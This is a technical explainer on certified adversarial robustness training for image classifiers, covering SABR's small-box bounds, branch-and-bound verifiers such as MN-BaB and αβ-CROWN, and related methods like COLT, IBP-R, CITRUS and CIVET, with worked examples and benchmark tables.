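SABR propagates a single small box. In principle, covering the whole perturbation set with such boxes and training on the worst of them would give a true bound. Müller and colleagues note that researchers had already done this for adversarial patches and geometric changes, where the number of boxes grows slowly or not at all with image size. When every pixel can change, the number grows exponentially. At $\lambda = 0.1$, covering the set would take ten boxes along each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, or $10^{3072}$ boxes in total.

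### The two-input example with smaller boxes

In the two-input example, $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, and the margin equals $2x_2$ throughout the perturbation set. An attack therefore lowers $x_2$ to 0.1. Changing $x_1$ does not affect the margin, so we leave it at 1 and use $(1, 0.1)$ as the attack point.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the small box has radius 0.1, and its centre may lie at most 0.1 from the original values. The projection therefore moves the attack point to $(1, 0.2)$. The hidden units have the ranges [1.0, 1.4] and [0.6, 1.0], so the guaranteed margin is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. For other values of $\lambda$ the bound is $0.2 - 0.4\lambda$:

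| $\lambda$ | Centre of the box | Bound on the margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (IBP training) | (1, 0.3) | −0.2 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.2) | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0.15) | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| 0 (adversarial training) | (1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.598 |

Every box in the table contains a point where the network reaches its true worst-case loss of 0.598, so none of the bounds falls below that value. A smaller box gives a bound closer to it.

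The version with three classes shows how this changes the trained network. There, a larger weight $w$ on $x_1$ makes the network more robust, but IBP training shrinks it because it loosens the bounds. The attack now lowers both inputs and ends at $(0.8, 0.1)$. The small box gives the guaranteed margins

$$0.2 - 0.4\lambda w \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.6w - 1 - 0.4\lambda .$$

The only term that penalises a large $w$ is $0.4\lambda w$, which shrinks with $\lambda$. Solving for the weight with the lowest loss gives:

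| $\lambda$ | Weight with the lowest training loss | True worst-case loss at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 0.727 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 0.664 |
| 0.25 | 2.40 | 0.630 |
| 0.1 | 3.01 | 0.610 |

Training on a smaller box keeps more of the useful weight and produces a more robust network. Interval bounds over the full perturbation set cannot certify any of these four networks, although all are robust at this input. Networks trained on smaller boxes therefore need a more precise verifier to certify them.

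### When the small box misses the worst point

Interval bounds never become looser when the box shrinks to a part of itself. The SABR loss therefore lies between two familiar quantities:

$$L\bigl(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}), y\bigr) \ \le\ L_{\text{SABR}} \ \le\ L_{\text{IBP}} .$$

The worst-case loss lies between the same two losses, but it can be higher or lower than the SABR loss. If the small box contains the worst point of the perturbation set, the SABR loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Otherwise, it may be lower than the worst-case loss.

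A network with one input shows how this can happen. Let $x = 0$ and $\epsilon = 1$, and let the margin be

$$m(x) = 1 - 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 1.5\,\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

The margin falls in both directions from 0, but faster to the left, where it reaches −0.5 at $x = -1$. If the attack starts to the right of 0, it follows the gradient to $x = 1$, where the margin is 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.25$ the small box is [0.5, 1], and its loss is 0.474. The true worst-case loss is 0.974, and the IBP loss for the whole set is 1.313. In this case SABR would assign too low a loss to an image that the network misclassifies at $x = -1$.

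Müller and colleagues tested how close the SABR estimate usually is by training a three-layer MNIST network with $\lambda = 0.1$ and computing the exact worst-case margin for 100 test images at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The estimate was often too optimistic, but on average it was closer to the exact value than either the IBP bound or the margin found by a PGD attack, even though that attack was much stronger than the one SABR uses.

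### Why the position of the box matters

At $\lambda = 0.05$, the small box covers a negligible part of the perturbation set, so its position should matter a lot. Müller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by training networks with different box centres and certifying the first 1,000 test images.

| Centre of the box | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| PGD point, projected (SABR) | 80.4% | 61.0% |
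| PGD point, not projected | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| Result of a one-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Original picture | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Random point | 84.1% | 28.3% |

Without an attack, certified accuracy falls by more than half, but a weak attack recovers most of the loss. Skipping the projection lets the box extend outside the perturbation set, but this makes a difference of only 0.9 percentage points, or nine images.

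Müller and colleagues found that, in trained networks, the interval loss of a small box was only slightly higher around an attack point than around the original image. The box's position therefore probably matters because it affects what the network learns. If every box is centred on the original image, training never covers the outer part of the perturbation set, so it does not push the network to keep its margins positive there.

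They also kept the SABR boxes and replaced IBP with the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds. Certified accuracy fell to 56.7%, while clean accuracy barely changed. Zhang and colleagues had found CROWN-IBP better than IBP for training on the full box at this radius. One plausible reason for the reversal is that a small box already removes most of the looseness, so a tighter relaxation adds little and is still harder to optimise.

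### How boxes grow inside a network

In the two-input example, both ReLUs stay on, and the excess in the bound shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$. In a deep network, the excess can shrink faster because of how ReLUs change the size of a box.

A linear layer multiplies the radius by the same factor however large the box is, and these factors compound with depth. Müller and colleagues measured the average factor in each layer of CNN7, trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

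| Layer | PGD | SABR | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Convolution 2 | 11.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
| Convolution 4 | 20.9 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Convolution 5 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 31.8 |
| Fully connected 1 | 30.6 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
| Fully connected 2 | 40.1 | 34.3 | 97.2 |

SABR training gives smaller factors than PGD training in every layer. The IBP-trained network has large factors in its later layers. This can be consistent with IBP's penalty on wide ranges, because the averages include neurons that are always off and pass no width on. A large factor in the last layer is also harmless if the clean margin grows with it.

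The effect of a ReLU depends on the position of the box. For an input range with centre $c$ and radius $\delta$, the output radius is

$$\delta_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \le -\delta \quad \text{(always off)} \\ (c + \delta)/2 & \text{if } -\delta < c < \delta \quad \text{(unstable)} \\ \delta & \text{if } c \ge \delta \quad \text{(always on).} \end{cases}$$

Now let $c$ vary from neuron to neuron with probability density $p$. As $\delta$ increases, the average output radius grows at the rate

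$$\frac{d}{d\delta}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_{\text{out}}] = P(c > \delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(-\delta < c < \delta).$$

For a tiny box almost no ReLU is unstable, and the rate equals the share of active neurons. For a huge box nearly all of them are unstable, and the rate is 1/2. In between, the rate itself changes by

$$\frac{d^2}{d\delta^2}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_{\text{out}}] = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(p(-\delta) - p(\delta)\bigr).$$

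Shi and colleagues assumed that the centres lie symmetrically around zero, as they do before training. The densities at $-z$ and $z$ then cancel, and each ReLU layer halves the radius whatever its size. Müller and colleagues assume instead that for every distance $z > 0$, centres at $-z$ are more common than centres at $z$. The second derivative of the average output radius with respect to the input radius is then always positive, so the average output radius grows more than proportionally with the input radius.

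Suppose three quarters of the centres are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and the rest evenly between 0 and 1. For input radii $\delta$ up to 1, the average output radius is $0.25\,\delta + 0.125\,\delta^2$, which grows faster than in proportion to $\delta$. The effect is much stronger if nearly all neurons are off. Müller and colleagues illustrate this with normally distributed centres of mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. In that case, raising $\delta$ from 0.1 to 1 makes the average output radius about 42 times as large.

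The theorem covers one ReLU layer, and its condition must hold at every distance from zero. Trained networks have more inactive than active neurons, which is consistent with the condition but does not prove it. Under this condition, the formula gives a rate of at most 1/2, so a ReLU layer in an IBP-trained network with 26% active neurons can at most roughly double its rate between tiny and huge boxes. Across the six ReLU layers of CNN7, these increases could still multiply to a factor of almost 50.

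Measurements on trained networks partly agree with the theory. For an IBP-trained network, the loss computed from interval bounds grew roughly exponentially with $\lambda$ over a wide range. For an adversarially trained network, it grew only slightly faster than linearly, which Müller and colleagues attribute to the network's many unstable ReLUs. Networks trained with SABR also showed faster than linear growth, so reducing $\lambda$ should weaken the regularisation more than proportionally.

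### What SABR achieved in 2022

Müller and colleagues chose a separate $\lambda$ for each benchmark. The table compares their results with the IBP networks of Shi and colleagues.

| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | $\lambda$ | IBP clean | IBP certified | SABR clean | SABR certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.4 | 98.84% | 97.95% | 99.23% | 98.22% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.6 | 97.67% | 93.10% | 98.75% | 93.40% |
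| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.1 | 66.84% | 52.85% | 79.24% | 62.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.7 | 48.94% | 34.97% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 0.4 | 25.92% | 17.87% | 28.85% | 20.46% |

SABR is better in every column, and its largest gain by far is on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Part of that gain comes from the verifier, since Müller and colleagues used branch-and-bound while Shi and colleagues certified with IBP alone. The IBP network in CTBENCH, which was also certified with a precise verifier, reached 55.99%, which still leaves SABR about seven points ahead in certified accuracy.

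Two earlier methods, COLT and IBP-R, had already closed most of the gap at this radius, but at 8/255 both certified less than 28%. SABR was the first method to do well at both radii, because $\lambda$ controls how much of the regularisation remains. It improved with later tuning, and Kaulen and colleagues now rank it as generally the strongest method where high clean accuracy matters most.

The network in the 2/255 row also used ReLU shrinking, which multiplies the output range of every unstable ReLU by 0.8. An input range of [−0.2, 0.4] then gives an output range of [0, 0.32] instead of [0, 0.4]. This slows the growth of the box further, but the computed loss is no longer an upper bound, even over the small box. Shrinking seems to have contributed little. Müller and colleagues used it only for this network, and another of their SABR networks reached 79.52% clean and 62.57% certified accuracy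 at the same radius without it.

### Gradients and active neurons

If SABR reduces over-regularisation, its updates should conflict less with clean accuracy. Müller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with one network trained by IBP and one trained by SABR with $\lambda = 0.05$. For each network, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradient of its own training loss with respect to the weights and the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

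| Compared with the gradient of | IBP loss | SABR loss |
|---|---|---|
| the clean loss | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| the adversarial loss | 0.80 | 0.91 |

For small steps of equal length, the improvement in the clean loss is proportional to this number. A step along the SABR gradient therefore gives 81% of the improvement from a step aimed only at the clean loss, compared with 56% for a step along the IBP gradient. The two gradients come from different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function. Close agreement with the adversarial loss is also expected when the box is tiny and next to the attack point.

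ReLU states give more direct evidence about the trained networks. Müller and colleagues counted active neurons on individual images, then used interval bounds over the whole perturbation set to count the neurons that could switch between active and inactive.

| Training | Active on a single picture | Always on | Always off | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 25.6% | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 34.3% | 62.0% | 3.7% |
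| PGD | 36.5% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 65.5% |

The SABR network has about as many active neurons as the adversarially trained (PGD) network and 37% more than the IBP network, so it uses capacity that IBP training switches off. It has three times as many unstable ReLUs as the IBP network, which makes verification harder, but about 18 times fewer than the PGD network. The PGD count is probably too high, because interval bounds are very loose on such a network and count as unstable many ReLUs that no allowed perturbation can switch.

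### Why the gain is small at 8/255

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR's clean accuracy is only 3.4 percentage points higher than IBP's. Its lead in certified accuracy disappears when both methods are tested with the same verifier. Using their own verifier, Müller and colleagues measured 35.30% for the published IBP network and 35.25% for a SABR network.

One reason is that SABR's box is much larger at 8/255. With $\lambda = 0.7$, its radius is 5.6/255, almost three times that of the entire perturbation set at 2/255 and 28 times that of the box SABR propagates at 2/255. Mao and colleagues found that the size of the propagated box affects how tight the bounds become much more than $\epsilon$ does. This fits the nearly equal tightness of their SABR and IBP networks at 8/255.

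A smaller $\lambda$ would loosen this constraint and raise clean and adversarial accuracy, but so many more ReLUs could switch that the verifier would fail on too many images.

Certified accuracy also has little room to rise. The IBP network withstands attacks on 35.43% of test images, and its certified accuracy is only 0.13 points lower. Easier verification could add at most those 0.13 points, so any larger gain would require a more robust network. In the CTBENCH results, PGD training, which uses no bounds, gave about 16 points more adversarial accuracy than IBP training at 2/255 but less than half a point more at 8/255. Weaker regularisation can therefore add almost no robustness at the larger radius.

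At 8/255, PGD training gives CNN7 about 30 points more clean accuracy than IBP does, and SABR recovers only about an eighth of this difference. At 2/255, the difference is 21 points, and SABR recovers more than half of it.

SortNet, an architecture whose design limits how much the output can change with the input, exceeded 35%, reaching 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255. It matched SABR or did slightly worse on the MNIST benchmarks, and did clearly worse on the other two. Each SortNet also protects against only one type of perturbation.

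### One perturbation for many pictures

Certified training usually assumes that an attacker can design a new perturbation for every picture. In practice, an attacker may have to choose one perturbation in advance and apply it to everything, for instance by putting a sticker on a camera lens. Researchers call this a universal adversarial perturbation. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, adapted small boxes to this weaker attacker. Their method, CITRUS, aims at the second of these two quantities instead of the first:

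$$\max_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[L(f_\theta(x + u), y)\bigr] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{v}\ L(f_\theta(x + v), y)\Bigr],$$

where the left side, with one shared perturbation $u$, describes the universal attacker and the right side the usual one. If brightening fools the network on one picture and darkening fools it on another, the usual attacker succeeds on both and the universal attacker on only one.

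CITRUS is built on the observation that a perturbation becomes dangerous in this setting only if it works on at least two pictures. For any given picture, it is therefore enough to consider perturbations that work on some other picture. The method first attacks each picture in a batch, which gives perturbations $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and then trains picture $i$ on small boxes around the perturbations of all the others:

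$$L_i = \sum_{j \ne i} L_{\text{IBP}}\ \text{on the box}\ B_{\lambda\epsilon}(x_i + v_j).$$

Xu and Singh used batches of five, which gives each picture four boxes. None of these boxes surrounds the point SABR would choose.

Certified accuracy under universal perturbations was measured on groups of five test images, by proving how many in each group must stay correctly classified under the worst single perturbation applied to all five. These figures are higher than ordinary certified accuracies and not comparable with them.

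| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | SABR clean | SABR certified (universal) | CITRUS clean | CITRUS certified (universal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.24% | 65.38% | 83.45% | 66.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 52.38% | 41.57% | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 28.85% | 21.53% | 35.62% | 26.27% |

On MNIST, the two methods differed by less than 0.3 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CITRUS had almost 11 points more clean accuracy than the other method and 1.7 points less certified accuracy. Adversarial training against universal perturbations gave 94.91% clean accuracy at this radius, but only 1.51% certified accuracy.

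Xu and Singh then added the missing box around each image's own attack point. Clean accuracy fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, and certified accuracy rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%. Defending against perturbations made for each image separately therefore accounts for nearly all of the extra loss in clean accuracy and adds almost no protection against universal perturbations. Training with CITRUS takes about five times as long as with SABR at this radius, and the time grows with the square of the batch size. Xu and Singh warn that CITRUS could give a false sense of security where attackers can adapt to each input.

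### Small boxes in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder compresses an input to a few latent numbers and reconstructs it from them. The encoder computes a mean and a standard deviation for each latent number, the model draws a random value from the corresponding normal distribution, and the decoder turns these values back into a picture. Because the output is random, a guarantee can hold only with a certain probability. *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee et al., 2025) introduces CIVET, a method that trains for such guarantees.

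CIVET first uses IBP to find the range of means and standard deviations that the encoder can produce over the perturbation set. It then chooses a box in the latent space that captures a required share of the probability, say 95%, for every distribution in that range. For example, if a latent variable can have a mean between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation between 1 and 2, the interval from −3.54 to 4.54 always captures at least 95% of the probability. CIVET then uses IBP to pass the box through the decoder and bound the reconstruction error. In training, it combines the bounds for boxes that capture 65%, 80% and 95% of the probability, which puts more weight on the smaller boxes.

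The table gives mean squared errors on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The certified error is an upper bound on the error that holds with at least 95% probability under any allowed perturbation.

| Training | Error on clean pictures | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.2098 |
| PGD | 0.0043 | 0.0760 |
| CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0153 |

CIVET lowers the certified error to a fifth of what PGD training achieves, but its clean error is about 50% higher than with ordinary training. IBP training causes the same trade-off in classifiers, and CIVET in its basic form propagates the full perturbation set through the encoder.

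Xu and colleagues therefore also tried it with SABR's small boxes, placed around the result of an attack on the autoencoder. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the clean error fell from 0.0062 to 0.0054, which removes more than a third of the increase over ordinary training. The certified error also fell slightly, from 0.0153 to 0.0151. They describe the test as preliminary and report it only for this dataset and radius.

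## What is proved about a network whose training loss was not a true bound?

The SABR loss can be lower than the worst-case loss. In the one-input example above, it was 0.474 even though an allowed perturbation fools the network. A true bound below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ would have proved the network robust at that input. One might therefore object that a network trained with SABR cannot be proved robust.

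The guarantee comes from a verifier run after training, not from the training loss. The verifier takes the finished weights and a test image and checks the full perturbation set of radius $\epsilon$, however small the boxes were in training. The training loss affects the result only through the weights. If SABR underestimates the worst case, the finished network may be vulnerable on some images, or robust there but hard to verify. Either outcome lowers certified accuracy without making any proof false.

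A network needs verification after training even if its training loss was a true bound, as it is with IBP. An IBP loss below $\ln 2$ on a training image proves that the network is robust at that image, but only with its current weights. The next update changes those weights, and the training loss is never computed on the test images, so it cannot certify robustness on them.

### How branch-and-bound proves a margin positive

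Most current verifiers use branch-and-bound. For each margin, the verifier starts with the whole perturbation set as a single piece and works as follows:

1. Compute a guaranteed minimum for the margin on the piece. If it is positive, this piece needs no more work.
2. Otherwise, look for an adversarial example, for instance by running the network at the point where the relaxation has its minimum. If the real margin there is negative, stop: the network is not robust at this picture.
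3. If neither step settles the piece, choose an unstable ReLU and split the piece in two. In one half the ReLU's input is at least zero, so its output equals its input. In the other half the input is at most zero and the output is zero.
4. Repeat with both halves until every piece has a positive minimum, an adversarial example turns up or time runs out.

The pieces together cover the perturbation set, so if the margin is positive on each piece, it is positive everywhere in the set. *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out that the procedure is sound as long as the bounds on the individual pieces are sound.

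Verification of the example on which SABR's training attack failed ends at the second step. The margin is $1 - 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 1.5\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Replacing both ReLUs with their upper lines gives the lower bound $0.5x$, which has its minimum of −0.5 at $x = -1$. The network's real margin there is also −0.5, so the verifier has found the adversarial example that the attack missed.

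A robust network can need a split. Let $x$ again range from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

$$m(x) = \text{ReLU}(2 - x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 1.9 .$$

The first ReLU is always on, so the margin equals $|x| + 0.1$ and never falls below 0.1. CROWN replaces the second ReLU with either 0 or $x$, which gives the lower bound $0.1 - x$ or $0.1 + x$. Each bound falls to −0.9 at one end of the range, where the real margin is 1.1, so the case stays undecided. Splitting the second ReLU gives the exact margin on each half of the range, which is $x + 0.1$ for $x \ge 0$ and $0.1 - x$ for $x \le 0$. Neither falls below 0.1 on its half, which completes the proof.

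This works only if the verifier uses the condition that defines each half. Over the whole range from −1 to 1, $x + 0.1$ still falls to −0.9. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that splitting every ReLU must settle the case, but *Fast and Complete* notes that this can fail even with sound bounds. β-CROWN solves the problem by subtracting a multiple of the condition. On the half where $x \ge 0$, the expression

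$$x + 0.1 - \beta x, \qquad \beta \ge 0,$$

can never exceed the margin, so its minimum over the whole range is a valid bound. With $\beta = 1$ this minimum is 0.1, which is exact. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the mixing weight in CROWN-IBP.) *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses the same idea to show that its verifier is complete: once it has split every ReLU, the network is linear on each piece, and the best multipliers make the bounds exact.

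A better relaxation can make the split unnecessary. In α-CROWN, the lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1. With slope 1/2, the bound on the example's margin is $0.1 - x + x = 0.1$, which proves robustness.

Saving splits matters because each one can double the remaining work. CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10, and 3.7% of them, or roughly 8,000, were unstable under interval bounds in the SABR network. Splitting them all would produce up to $2^{8000}$ pieces. A proof is feasible only if the bounds turn positive after far fewer splits, so verifiers tighten the bounds again after each one. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the choice of which ReLU to split next as decisive for how well the method scales. De Palma and colleagues base this choice partly on the area of the triangle that encloses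 the ReLU's graph, which is $-lu/2$ for an input range $[l, u]$. A ReLU whose range extends far on both sides of zero is therefore a good candidate.

### MN-BaB, OVAL and αβ-CROWN

Most of the recent results come from three branch-and-bound verifiers. Müller and colleagues certified their SABR networks with MN-BaB, which adds constraints that bound several ReLUs jointly.

De Palma and colleagues used OVAL, which first tries methods that need little compute. In their setup these are IBP and CROWN, which are enough for many images. For the rest, OVAL uses α-CROWN to tighten the input ranges of the unstable ReLUs, then starts splitting, using β-CROWN to compute the bounds and running repeated attacks of up to 500 steps. Each image gets at most 1,800 seconds, though except on MNIST, OVAL may stop much sooner if it predicts a timeout.

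αβ-CROWN combines the adjustable slopes with the multipliers. Kaulen and colleagues ran it in its standard configuration with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. On CIFAR-10 it handled up to 1,024 pieces of a CNN7 problem at once on a graphics card.

The share of images certified for a fixed network can depend heavily on the verifier. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* compares MN-BaB with an older verifier, ERAN, on the first 1,000 MNIST test images. For one network at $\epsilon = 0.18$, ERAN certified 0.5% of the images and MN-BaB certified 19.2%, in less time per image. Attacks failed on 37.3% of the images, so MN-BaB left almost half of those undecided. On a smaller network at $\epsilon = 0.12$, ERAN certified more images than MN-BaB, 73.2% compared with 71.0%.

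Certified accuracy counts only the images for which the verifier completes a proof, so a timeout lowers it as much as a successful attack or a wrong prediction on the clean image. A longer time limit can therefore raise certified accuracy but not lower it.

### How much regularisation a proof needs

Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with subselection ratios $\lambda$ from 0.0125 to 1 and certified each with three verifiers on the first 1,000 test images. The verifiers were Box (interval bounds alone), DeepPoly (the relaxation also known as CROWN) and MN-BaB. They also attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD and five random restarts.

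At $\lambda = 1$, which is IBP training, the three verifiers certified almost the same share of images. As $\lambda$ fell, clean and adversarial accuracy rose, but Box certified far fewer images. Training had also used interval bounds, but only over small boxes, and a certificate needs bounds for the full perturbation set. DeepPoly maintained its certified accuracy down to smaller values of $\lambda$ than Box did, but that accuracy didn't improve as the networks became more accurate. With MN-BaB, certified accuracy first rose and then fell.

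The rise in certified accuracy is further evidence that IBP training regularises more than a proof requires when the verifier is precise enough. The later fall shows that some regularisation is necessary in practice. Adversarial accuracy was still rising, so certified accuracy probably fell because MN-BaB left more images undecided. Müller and colleagues suggest that the additional accuracy may depend on interactions between neurons that only MN-BaB captures. The pattern was the same at perturbation radii of 2/255 and 8/255, and was more pronounced in a narrower network, which IBP training over-regularises more easily. De Palma and colleagues later saw similar curves for other losses that mix attacks with bounds. The best mixture for those losses also depends on the verifier.

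Kaulen and colleagues provide figures for a similar comparison. They retrained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with the published settings for each method and certified the networks with CROWN alone, without any splitting:

| Training | $\epsilon$ | Clean | Adversarial | Certified by CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.35% | 57.50% | 53.21% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.66% | 64.06% | 46.29% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.04% | 36.93% | 33.63% |
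| SABR | 8/255 | 51.67% | 38.77% | 34.47% |

At 2/255, CROWN certifies fewer images for SABR than for IBP. Müller and colleagues certified 62.84% with MN-BaB for a SABR network with the same settings, so SABR's advantage at this radius depends on branch-and-bound. At 8/255, CROWN alone comes within a percentage point of the 35.13% they certified.

### The share left undecided

Müller and colleagues measured adversarial and certified accuracy with MN-BaB on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, for their own networks and for published ones. The gap between the two is the share left undecided:

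| Training | $\epsilon$ | Clean | Adversarial | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.42% | 66.17% | 61.02% | 5.15% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 71.27% | 59.58% | 58.19% | 1.39% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.52% | 65.76% | 62.57% | 3.19% |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.69% | 31.81% | 27.60% | 4.21% |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 45.41% | 33.33% | 33.18% | 0.15% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.00% | 35.70% | 35.25% | 0.45% |

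At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the SABR network misclassifies 20.48% of the clean pictures, and attacks succeed on another 13.76%. The network is proved robust on 62.57%. For the remaining 319 pictures (3.19%), there is neither a proof nor a successful attack.

COLT withstands attack on slightly more images than SABR at 2/255 but is certified on fewer, because more of its images are undecided, meaning that the attack fails but robustness isn't proved. The CROWN-IBP network has fewer undecided images than SABR, but even if it were robust on all of them, its robust accuracy would still be below SABR's certified accuracy.

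### What the proofs cost

Verification can take longer than training. Müller and colleagues needed about 28 hours to certify a SABR network on CIFAR-10 with MN-BaB, four times as long as training, though the two ran on different graphics cards. Kaulen and colleagues found that at 2/255, αβ-CROWN took an average of 52 seconds per picture for SABR networks and 7 seconds for IBP networks. At 8/255, the averages were 16 and 14 seconds.

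Most of the verification time goes to a few difficult pictures. Kaulen and colleagues verified 11 SABR networks at 2/255, which took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture and 227 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. About 86% of the 1,585 hours therefore went into searches that had already run for 100 seconds. At most about 7% of the pictures can have needed that long, because the average under the shorter limit was 7.4 seconds.

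The shorter limit lowered certified accuracy somewhat but hardly changed which networks were on the Pareto front. A network is on the front if no other network is at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in one. Kaulen and colleagues describe the reduction in time as more than tenfold, although these totals give a factor of seven. On TinyImageNet they needed 250 seconds per picture to preserve the front, which halved SABR's total from 888 to 445 hours. They recommend short limits for comparing configurations and long ones for final results. They also argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more pictures.

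### What a certificate covers

Each certificate applies to one set of weights, one labelled image, and one perturbation set. If someone retrains the network or rounds its weights to save memory, the old proofs no longer apply. A proof at radius 2/255 also covers every smaller radius, but not 3/255. It covers rotations and other changes only when the resulting image stays inside the same perturbation set. Müller and colleagues warn that good benchmark results do not necessarily mean a network is robust enough for safety-critical use.

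The proof also depends on the software. The mathematics assumes exact arithmetic, but both the network and the verifier usually round their results to a limited number of digits. A verifier that ignores rounding could certify an image whose guaranteed margin is barely above zero, even though the network as run misclassifies a permitted perturbation of that image. A programming error in the bounds could also invalidate many certificates. Branch-and-bound does not protect against such an error because its soundness depends on those bounds.

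Certified accuracy on a test set can serve as an estimate for new pictures, but not as a guarantee. With 10,000 randomly chosen pictures, a result of 62.57% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. This assumes that the new pictures resemble the test set and that the test set was not used to choose the network. But researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate pictures instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method.

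One can also run the verifier on a new picture after deployment, when the correct label is unknown. The verifier can then prove only that the network gives the same answer throughout the box around that picture, and that answer may be wrong. The proof is still useful if an attacker has already altered the picture by at most $\epsilon$, because the original then lies inside the box and the network would have given it the same answer.

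## What other ways are there to combine attacks with bounds during training?

SABR starts with an attack and then propagates a small box around the point the attack finds. COLT and TAPS first bound what the early layers can produce, then search inside those bounds for a point that the later layers misclassify. IBP-R and AdvIBP compute an attack and interval bounds separately and train on both.

### COLT: attacks on hidden layers

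Balunovic and Vechev, in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, introduced COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training) in 2020. It trains a network in stages:

1. Train the whole network on attack points from the perturbation set, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Freeze the first layer and enclose everything it can output in a relaxation.
3. Attack the remaining layers from inside this relaxation and train them on the points the attack finds.
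4. Freeze the next layer and repeat, moving towards the output.

The relaxation is a zonotope, which writes each neuron as a weighted sum of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. In the earlier two-input example, the hidden units become $h_1 = 1.3 + 0.2e_1 + 0.2e_2$ and $h_2 = 0.7 + 0.2e_1 - 0.2e_2$. The variable $e_1$ cancels in the margin $h_1 - h_2$, so the zonotope gives the true minimum of 0.2, whereas IBP gives −0.2. Unstable ReLUs make zonotopes inexact, so the attack may find hidden values that no allowed picture produces. Training on these values makes the later layers more robust to the relaxation's errors.

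In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) criticise COLT for freezing layers. When an attack succeeds because the relaxation is loose, COLT can correct only the later layers, because the earlier ones are frozen. They conclude that COLT never trains the network specifically for precise bounds. This is slightly too strong, because each stage also penalises loose relaxation at the next layer, just before that layer is frozen.

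COLT is also slow, and it is hard to tune because each stage can have its own radius, penalty weight and learning rate. The original program took 48 hours to train a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Certification used mixed-integer programming, and the code's publisher, SRI Lab, ETH Zurich (2020), warns that certifying the full test set can take several days.

### IBP-R: a wider attack and a penalty on looseness

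De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, wanted COLT's results without the stages. IBP-R trains all layers at once on the loss

$$L\bigl(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}), y\bigr) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_k \max(0, -l_k)\,\max(0, u_k) + \mu \sum_j |\theta_j| .$$

The attack point $x_{\text{adv}}$ comes from a larger box than the one to be certified. The larger box has a radius of $2.1\epsilon$ when $\epsilon = 2/255$ and $1.7\epsilon$ when $\epsilon = 8/255$. A network that withstands the wider attack should have larger margins inside the original box, so the verifier can tolerate looser bounds.

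The second term adds up the areas of the triangles that enclose the unstable ReLUs. IBP computes the ranges $[l_k, u_k]$, again for the larger box. A range of [−0.2, 0.6] gives an area of 0.06, while [0.3, 1.1] is just as wide but adds nothing because the ReLU is stable. The IBP loss penalises any width that reaches the output, even if every ReLU on the way is stable. The area penalty therefore targets what makes branch-and-bound difficult and constrains the network less elsewhere. The last term keeps the weights small.

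De Palma and colleagues also tried switching off the area penalty for images on which the training attack succeeds, because a tight relaxation cannot help prove robustness where the network isn't robust. At 8/255, this raised clean accuracy from 51.43% to 52.74% but slightly lowered certified accuracy, from 27.87% to 27.55%.

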